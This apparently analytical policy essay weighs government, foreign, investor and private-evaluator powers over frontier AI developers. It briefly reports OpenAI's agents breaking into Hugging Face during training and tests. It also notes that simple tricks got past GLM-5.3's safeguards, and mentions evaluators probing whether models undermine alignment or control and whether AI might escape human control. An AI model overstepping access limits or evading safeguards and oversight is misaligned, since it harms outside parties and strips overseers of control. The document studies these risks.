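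A two-month seizure would also matter more for a frontier AI developer than it did for the steel companies, which got their mills back. Officials could copy the developer's models during that time, and no court could be sure of recovering every copy.

Congress can also legislate hastily in a crisis. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the National Security Agency later relied on one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. Emergency laws for AI could similarly outlast the emergency.

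Once a government had taken over one frontier developer, it would have reasons to take over the others and merge them. A single project is easier to guard, and merging stops American companies from racing each other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gradual, international version of this, run as a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining projects before seeking agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by Big Tech or by one state. He also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and a government acting in a panic would skip most of that work.

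Even the careful version would replace what might have been four projects with one. If each company again has an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic release, merging four into one equally careful project would cut the total risk from about 19% to 5%. But the merged project would have no rivals whose models could expose a secret loyalty or help resist a coup, and its leaders would work closely with a government that already has an army. Belfield's allies might supply some of the missing checks if the project couldn't run without their consent, but they would supply very few if all the chips were in Texas.

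In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging the Western AGI projects. They expected a merger to concentrate power, and found it unclear whether it would slow the race with China or make models harder to steal. They thought it more useful to work on safeguards that would help with either one project or several.

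Congress could give the president a less drastic power to use on the day of the disaster, such as suspending one model for 30 days unless a judge extends the order. A president might still go further, as Truman did. The power could also make a takeover easier, because officials who enforced the suspension would learn where the developers keep their models and who can grant access to them. But a president who went further would at least have to explain to a judge why a 30-day suspension wasn't enough.

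## Foreign governments as rivals and as rule-makers

People who oppose AI safety powers because of China at least name who they expect to gain if American officials restrain American companies. It is the Chinese government, which Americans can't vote out or take to court.

Control can also pass abroad without any race. Even if Washington makes no binding rules for frontier models, American companies that want European customers have to follow the European Union's.

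### The race argument

The argument that safety powers would help China has four steps:

1. A safety power slows American developers.
2. The delay is longer than their lead over China.
3. Chinese developers don't slow down too.
4. The country that gets ahead can turn its lead into lasting power.

The argument depends on all four steps. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI wins" states only the last one. Dario Amodei agrees with that step. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". But Amodei wants officials to be able to block dangerous models, because he thinks democracies can slow down together without losing their lead. The AI Futures Project expects the necessary slowdown to outlast any American lead, so it wants a deal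 with China.

### Which powers slow development

Disclosure and testing take up staff time but hardly slow research. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and officials take 30 days to test each one before release. Customers get every model a month late, but the company keeps training during the tests, so the tenth model is delayed no longer than the first. If officials instead suspended all research for 30 days before each model, the delays would add up, and the tenth would arrive about ten months late.

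| Power | Does it slow American development? | Other effects on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring disclosure | Hardly | Can reveal weak security |
| Testing before release | Hardly, if training continues | Gives thieves another place to look for the model |
| Stopping a release | Only through lost revenue | Gives rivals less to copy |
| Stopping or delaying training | Yes | Can buy time to improve security |
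| Controlling computing power | Yes, potentially across the whole industry | Can slow a rival that needs the same chips |

The entry about copying refers to distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to distil American models. Distillation requires querying the better model, so an order that keeps a model off the market could slow Chinese developers as well as cost its American developer money.

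Even a power that does slow training may delay companies less than it seems to, because accidents also slow them down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented some of these, the net delay would be smaller than the official one. He suggests it could even be zero, which seems optimistic for a long suspension but reasonable for a short one.

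### How far behind is China?

The best recent figures come from open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its developer released it in November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a single reading can mislead.

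The open-weight lag also only roughly indicates how far China trails. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so by this measure China leads the United States in open models by about three months. Chinese companies may also have closed models that are better than their open ones.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI compared models' hacking abilities in October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Earlier, in July, British and American government testers gave the previous Kimi model, K3, an overall hacking score of 32.2%, against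 an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 had been only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it was released.

The gap between finished models, including those that companies keep to themselves, matters more for the race than the gap between public releases, but outsiders can't measure it. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company waits one month. A public gap of three months would mean the Chinese company finished its model six months after the American one. If Chinese companies waited longer than American ones, the real gap would be smaller than the public one. A safety rule that delayed American releases would also shrink the public gap without bringing China closer in research.

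Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put the overall American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei estimates that it seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

A 30-day test fits easily within a lead of six months. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days probably does too, if what matters is the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project's longer estimate, of up to five months for white-collar work, would use up most of the lead. A pause of several years would last several times as long as the lead.

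### Would China slow down too?

Beijing responded within two days to the September calls for a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

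On December 2, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

These statements suggest that China wouldn't copy an American slowdown out of goodwill, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would accept a deal. In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, so the commerce ministry was rejecting a joint slowdown that came with a plan to keep China behind. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained about this. Another researcher noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open models, so it would profit from restrictions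 on them.

The United States and China have cooperated to some extent. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps in September towards a hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents. Sullivan thinks China isn't ready for an agreement on pacing but expects the two countries to negotiate eventually. Lifland hopes his proposed pause would help such talks, and if they failed, he would want the United States to look for ways to slow China down. Nobody knows whether Beijing would see a pause as a sign of seriousness or as an opportunity, and any deal would need a way to detect cheating.

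For now, it is safest to assume that China won't slow down. That is a reason to deny the government a safety power only if the power would delay American companies by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

### What a lead is worth

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also worried that such AI could make autocratic repression permanent. If China had such a lead, the checks on it would be weak. Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, Chinese courts answer to the Party, and foreign governments would have little besides their armies and the threat of sanctions to restrain it.

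China is a few months behind the United States, and a country that falls slightly behind can usually catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this didn't give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. The worrying case is that AI research speeds up so much that a few months' lead at the critical moment becomes decisive. People who expect this have good reason to fear losing even a short lead, and also to fear that the leading American company will lose control of its AI during those months.

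Parrack thinks the more important lead is in computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. In his example, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, because running more experiments at once has diminishing returns. The American company could therefore slow down to fix its safety problems and still match the Chinese company's pace.

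Computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run its models, 17 times China's 0.5. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could run far more of them. However, several rival companies hold the American computing power, while China might pool its own behind one project.

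Countries may also be competing in more than one AI race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress. For example, Beijing's "AI Plus" initiative, which Brookings describes elsewhere, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services. A country could win the race to spread AI with models a few months behind the best, and a limit on American frontier training would have little effect on the result.

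### Chips and export controls

Washington already has one strong power over the race, which is to refuse export licenses for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls slow the rival directly, so they can give American developers more time to spend on safety.

How well export controls work depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is close to Parrack's ratio of nine to one. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres bring its effective share closer to 40%. If Sullivan is right, the American advantage is nearer to 2.5 to one, and Parrack's argument is much weaker. Curbing smuggling and remote access might then do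 more for the American lead than exempting American companies from a safety test.

Amodei wants Washington to tighten the controls and stop the smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes him. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure because they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and he argues that the United States does better when the whole world builds on American technology. Parekh says the two men have been on opposite sides all year over both China and open models. Huang may be right that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, but Chinese factories are still far behind, and the race argument depends mostly on the next few years. He also has a great deal to gain from selling to China. Parekh adds that a cap on computing power for AI research would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas blocking models by how dangerous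 they are would not, so Nvidia has a stake in which safety power Congress chooses.

Trump's position is harder to reconcile with his own argument. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Anyone who thinks losing the race would be a disaster should worry at least as much about selling China better chips as about a 30-day test. Huang's reasons could justify the sales, but they also imply that a few months' lead isn't important enough to rule out every safety measure that causes a delay.

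### Stolen models

A frontier model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them gets what the developer spent billions of dollars to make. Citing a 2024 RAND study, Parrack argues that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need help. He also argues that China could close most of its gap with the United States overnight by stealing models or research secrets, or by distillation.

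Withholding safety powers can therefore help a rival. Amodei's June proposals would require developers to meet strong security standards and test their defences regularly. Officials could use disclosure and inspection to check whether a company met those standards, and stop authority to keep it from training a more dangerous model until it did.

A security rule that slows a company could still protect its lead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an American developer is six months ahead and has a 30% chance of losing its best model to thieves, which would wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is then 4.2 months. A rule that delays its research by a month but cuts the chance of theft to 10% would raise the expected lead to 4.5 months. If the rule delayed research by two months instead, the expected lead would fall to 3.6 months, and the company would be better off without the rule.

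The example exaggerates what a theft achieves, since the thief still needs chips to run the model and people who can improve on it. Officials could also make theft easier by keeping a copy of every frontier model in a government laboratory, which would be an excellent target. Testers should therefore work on the developer's own machines where they can.

Companies also have their own reasons to guard their models. But a company will tend to spend less on security than the country would want, because the company risks only its own business, while the country risks its lead.

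A rival can also undo a safety decision without stealing anything. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April to give defenders a head start. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. (Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, but Epoch AI also scored the two models close together.) The restriction gave defenders about five months, during which Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. An American official with stop authority could have ordered the same restriction but couldn't have made it last any longer, because a company in Beijing decided whether to release GLM-5.3.

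### Rules from Brussels

The European Union's AI Act is the kind of law that Congress hasn't passed. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

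Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. So European law already requires the kind of security that would protect the American lead.

These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. Acting through its AI Office, it can now:

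- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code;
- require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk;
- restrict a model's availability in Europe, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office can therefore require disclosure, test models and stop a release, but only in Europe.

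It also has a lot of discretion because, as Just Security pointed out, neither the act nor the non-binding guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk. This makes it hard for a developer to know in advance what would get its model withdrawn. The powers are only four months old, and the AI Office can begin with a private "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal demand, so there is little evidence yet of how willing it is to use the strongest ones.

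In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the EU's AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. They would not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and they would have the AI Office supervise more of the products that companies build on their own models.

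European rules can protect people outside Europe. A company that tests a model for the AI Office learns about dangers that would affect Americans too, and it may find one set of safety procedures cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards the "Brussels effect". The effect is weaker for an order to withdraw a model, because the company can keep selling the model everywhere else. Companies can also withhold models from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. And the AI Office has little power over a model that a developer uses only for its own research in California.

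### Who can take part in Europe's decisions

American developers can easily take part in the EU's regulatory process. They have lawyers and lobbyists in Brussels, the Commission must hear them before it fines them, and they can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. They also helped shape the code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts, some from outside Europe, wrote the code with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

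Ordinary Americans have much less of a say. A patient in Ohio whose hospital depends on the AI Office to catch a dangerous model can't vote for the European Parliament, and the act defines systemic risk by its effects on Europe. She could write to the Commission, but Komesar would expect few people in her position to bother. The companies will therefore be better represented in Brussels than the Americans their models might harm. (Europeans have had the same problem with decisions made in San Francisco.)

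The US government can still put pressure on foreign governments. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. Such threats could deter European officials from using a safety rule to favour a European developer such as Mistral. They could also persuade the Commission to leave a dangerous American model on the market in return for lower tariffs on cars.

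## Open-weight models, investors, suppliers and private evaluators

Private parties other than the developers hold some of the power over frontier AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use or modify it as they like. Chip makers and investors can influence which companies are able to train the next frontier model, and outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What happens after an open release

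When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them controls a copy. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own records and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or comes into conflict with the government. The developer cannot read what the doctors type or cut off their access.

Nobody can cut off a criminal's access to an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests and ban the accounts behind them. The policy researcher Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers of open models often can't monitor use. People who have the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

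An open release is also permanent. If a closed model turns out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, its developer can withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open model can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but anyone who has downloaded the model and wants to design pathogens will keep it. The European AI Office can order a recall, but the order won't erase downloaded copies. Anyone who wants to prevent misuse reliably has to act before the release.

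Open weights spread the use of AI much more evenly than they spread power. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least 13 of them. A hospital with 13 chips could run one copy, while a company with 130,000 could run 10,000 copies and use them all on the same problem. The richest developers can also train a better model and keep it to themselves. Even among publicly available models, the best open-weight one was about three months behind the best in early December 2026.

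### Does openness protect against concentrated power?

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the researcher and teacher Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that proposals to license frontier developers would concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, he wrote, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore let the public use only a narrow service, while people inside a few companies keep the full model. He predicted that everyone who craves power would then try to steal the model, train their own, or get a job at one of the companies or in the government departments that oversee them. He thought the licensing board itself might become the most powerful group in the world.

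Howard preferred open models because they would give the many people who want to defend against misuse tools as good as the attackers'. He would regulate risky applications, such as those in medicine, but not model training.

Howard was right to worry about insiders. His argument anticipated the one Davidson and colleagues made two years later, about executives who use exclusive access to a model to seize power. But he now looks wrong to have claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, on the grounds that models do nothing until somebody uses them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own training and tests, and a rule that covered only risky applications would probably not have applied to them.

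Ball defended open models more cautiously in 2025. He thought the benefits of open models at the frontier, including competition and open science, probably outweighed their marginal risks (the harm people can do with them beyond what they could do anyway), but that this could change with the next generation of models.

It may have changed already, because China's GLM-5.3 can hack about as well as the models OpenAI released in the spring. An attacker can also run GLM-5.3 on rented chips without risking the account they could lose by using OpenAI's models, so the marginal risk is larger than a comparison of the models' abilities would suggest.

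Part of the case against openness concerns who decides whether to publish a model. The more companies can publish a dangerous model, the more likely one of them will wrongly conclude that publishing is safe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Once one company publishes, the others can't prevent the harm by holding back, even if they judged the danger correctly.

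Both sides have a point because they are worried about different dangers. Open models protect customers well against a company that wants to spy on them or overcharge them, because customers can switch to a model they run themselves. They protect much less well against a company with 10,000 copies of a better model, and they also help criminals. Giving defenders a model some months before publishing it would keep much of the benefit and avoid some of the harm, at least until a rival that is unwilling to wait develops a comparable model.

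### Suppliers and investors

A developer needs chips and money to train a frontier model, so whoever supplies them has some power over whether the training happens. Suppliers and investors can use that power without saying anything about whether the model is dangerous. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can choose which customers get the newest ones first. A cloud provider can refuse to renew a contract, and an investor can refuse to fund the next data centre.

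The sums involved make developers very dependent. Anthropic's recent computing deals are worth up to $517 billion by one estimate, more than six times what it raised when it went public. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that many of these commitments stretch years ahead, and conclude that the capital behind the companies "bets on speed" and prevents them from slowing down.

Anthropic's November delay suggests this is slightly overstated, but fixed bills do make a long pause harder than a short one. If a developer owed $50 billion a year for computing power and stopped training for two years, it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, but it would still owe $100 billion, and its models would fall further behind its rivals'.

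Microsoft's response to Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 showed how much influence a supplier and investor can have over an AI company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and provided its computing power, but had no seat on the board that fired him. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, which made the employees' threat to leave much more believable.

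Competition limits suppliers' power. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, so a developer that Nvidia turned away could turn to them, although both also train models that compete with their customers'. Suppliers also make money by selling to everyone, which makes them less likely to abuse their position. But it also makes them a poor safeguard, because a chip maker that cut off a reckless developer would lose one of its best customers.

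The public can see very little of this. The $517 billion figure is an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, because the companies don't publish most of their contracts. Anthropic now has to disclose more as a listed company, though it can redact some commercial terms. American law generally lets a company choose its customers. If a chip maker turned a developer away because the two chief executives disliked each other, it could say it had run out of chips. An official who refused a licence for the same reason would normally have to explain the refusal in court.

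Governments can use this private power too. A president with no authority over training runs could still pressure Nvidia, which needs his administration's permission to export its best chips, to delay a disfavoured developer's order. The developer might never learn the reason for the delay. Denying officials a licensing scheme therefore doesn't entirely prevent them from using chips to punish a company.

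### Ball's private regulators

Some proposals would have private organisations do most of a regulator's work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments license several private regulators in each field. Every company would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete to offer cheaper and more efficient oversight.

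Ball adapted this idea to frontier AI and made it voluntary. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private body publishes safety and security standards. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, which audits it once a year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort liability, meaning that people harmed by somebody else's misuse of its model can't sue it for damages.
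4. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can revoke it if the developer breaks the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that was negligent, for example by ignoring violations.

A developer would want to pick the most lenient body. To counter this, Ball proposes that when a body loses its licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid a body that certifies careless ones.

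Ball thinks developers need protection because intelligence, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to be held responsible for all of them. Victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that juries with no expertise would end up writing the first AI safety standards. But the protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the attack on Hugging Face.

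The scheme answers the fear of repurposing well. A president who wanted to punish one developer couldn't revoke its permission to train, because developers wouldn't need permission. The commission could revoke the licence of the developer's private regulator, but that would also hurt the regulator's other clients, and Ball would require a finding of negligence. He would also deny the commission broad power to make rules. Some pressure would still be possible, since the president would appoint some commissioners and the commission could investigate certified developers. A developer that felt mistreated could leave the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits.

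A reckless developer could leave just as easily. The private bodies can't stop a release, and the threat of lawsuits may not deter a company that couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster.

The private bodies would also have very few clients. If three of them shared five frontier developers and relied on fees, each would have one or two clients, and revoking a certificate could cost a body half its income. Credit-rating agencies had a milder version of this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball discusses ways to keep staff independent, such as making them sell their shares in AI companies, but those rules wouldn't make a body less dependent on its biggest client. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a body's licence, because doing so could remove protection from half the industry.

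### Evaluators inside the companies

Without waiting for a law, Anthropic and OpenAI acted on their September promises to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators inside a company can check its records to see how it trained a model and what went wrong during training, which they would have to guess if they saw only the finished model.

By October 15, METR had begun work at Anthropic and would publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

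The evaluators' assignments are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR has the broader task of looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.

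None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer worried about her manager would probably keep it to herself. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI embedded evaluators without being forced to, but thinks the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

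#### Who pays them

Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is nonetheless directly funding the embedded evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract, but it is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

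METR is in a better position. It is funded by donations and accepts none from employees of frontier developers. It also takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free access to their models.

#### Who can dismiss them

AI companies can end private evaluators' access. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after months or weeks, and it doesn't have to renew them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority at Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, and he is right that it overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor who finds something embarrassing.

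#### What they can do about a problem

None of the evaluators can stop a training run or a release, but they can publish what they find, within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that these rested on redacted evidence, so readers know when they have to trust METR.

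Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

Publishing evaluators' findings can have real effects. NPR reports that METR's findings about Anthropic alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation of AI that builds its own successors. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

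Even a fully independent evaluator would struggle to certify a model as safe. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She works at METR, an evaluator, so she has no obvious reason to talk down her own profession. Government inspectors and Ball's private bodies would have the same difficulty. For now, outsiders can learn more from the evidence itself than from a certificate, so Anthropic's redactions do more harm than they would in a mature field like accounting.

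Without waiting for Congress, a company could give its evaluators the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers at first only publish how they make decisions, and eventually sign contracts that give an outsider the power to stop them. A developer could still break the contract and pay damages, or decline to renew it. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. Such a law could prevent companies from dismissing evaluators at will, but someone in government would have to decide which evaluators qualify.

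## A public regulator as one more imperfect institution

A government body that licensed evaluators and acted on their findings would be a regulator, and it would have its own failings. No American regulator has stop authority over frontier AI, and the European AI Office's powers are new, so there is almost no record of how such a regulator performs. The best available evidence comes from proposals for an American regulator, several of them written by the companies it would oversee, and from the records of regulators in other industries.

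### What the proposals would let officials do

In a June essay, Amodei proposed treating frontier models like airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers and can ground afterwards. A qualified third party would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block or reverse a release only because of one of those four dangers, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Under the framework Amodei's company published with the essay, fines would depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

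His November essay names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. Officials could block training and internal use as well as releases, subject to what Lifland quotes as "a well-defined administrative process". The speed limit is his waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

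Anthropic wants the law to impose a delay four to six times as long as the 14 days it is trying itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If so, the company won't risk the longer delay alone, which is a decent argument for having a regulator.

Other proposals give officials less power. OpenAI published a blueprint in June under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches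 Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the court could halt the model for 45 days.

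| Proposal | Who tests models | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nobody |
| Amodei's plan, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | Officials, for releases |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Amodei's principles, November | Government agencies or licensed private testers | Officials, for releases, training and internal use |

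### Capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Frontier AI looks vulnerable to this because about five developers have billions of dollars at stake, while each member of the public has a small and uncertain stake. Komesar calls the political advantage of such concentrated interests minoritarian bias.

A regulator would also depend on those developers for most of what it knew. Suppose an official must choose between two ways of testing whether a model can escape its controls. Engineers from three companies sincerely argue that the harder test is unrealistic. Nobody who disagrees has seen the models, so the official picks the easier test. After ten choices like this, the tests are easy enough for every model to pass. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the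 companies it evaluates. She thinks the government could hire the talent and do the work itself.

Private testing again raises the problem of who pays. Under the leaked draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator can still worry about being rehired. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set standards for evaluators, which the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to do.

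Regulatory capture can begin before a regulator exists, if the industry writes the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that critics of Anthropic's draft bill came mostly from the AI safety movement, and that the company said it would revise the text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the promised changes missed the main problem, because a company that circulates a weak bill tells Congress it would accept one. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

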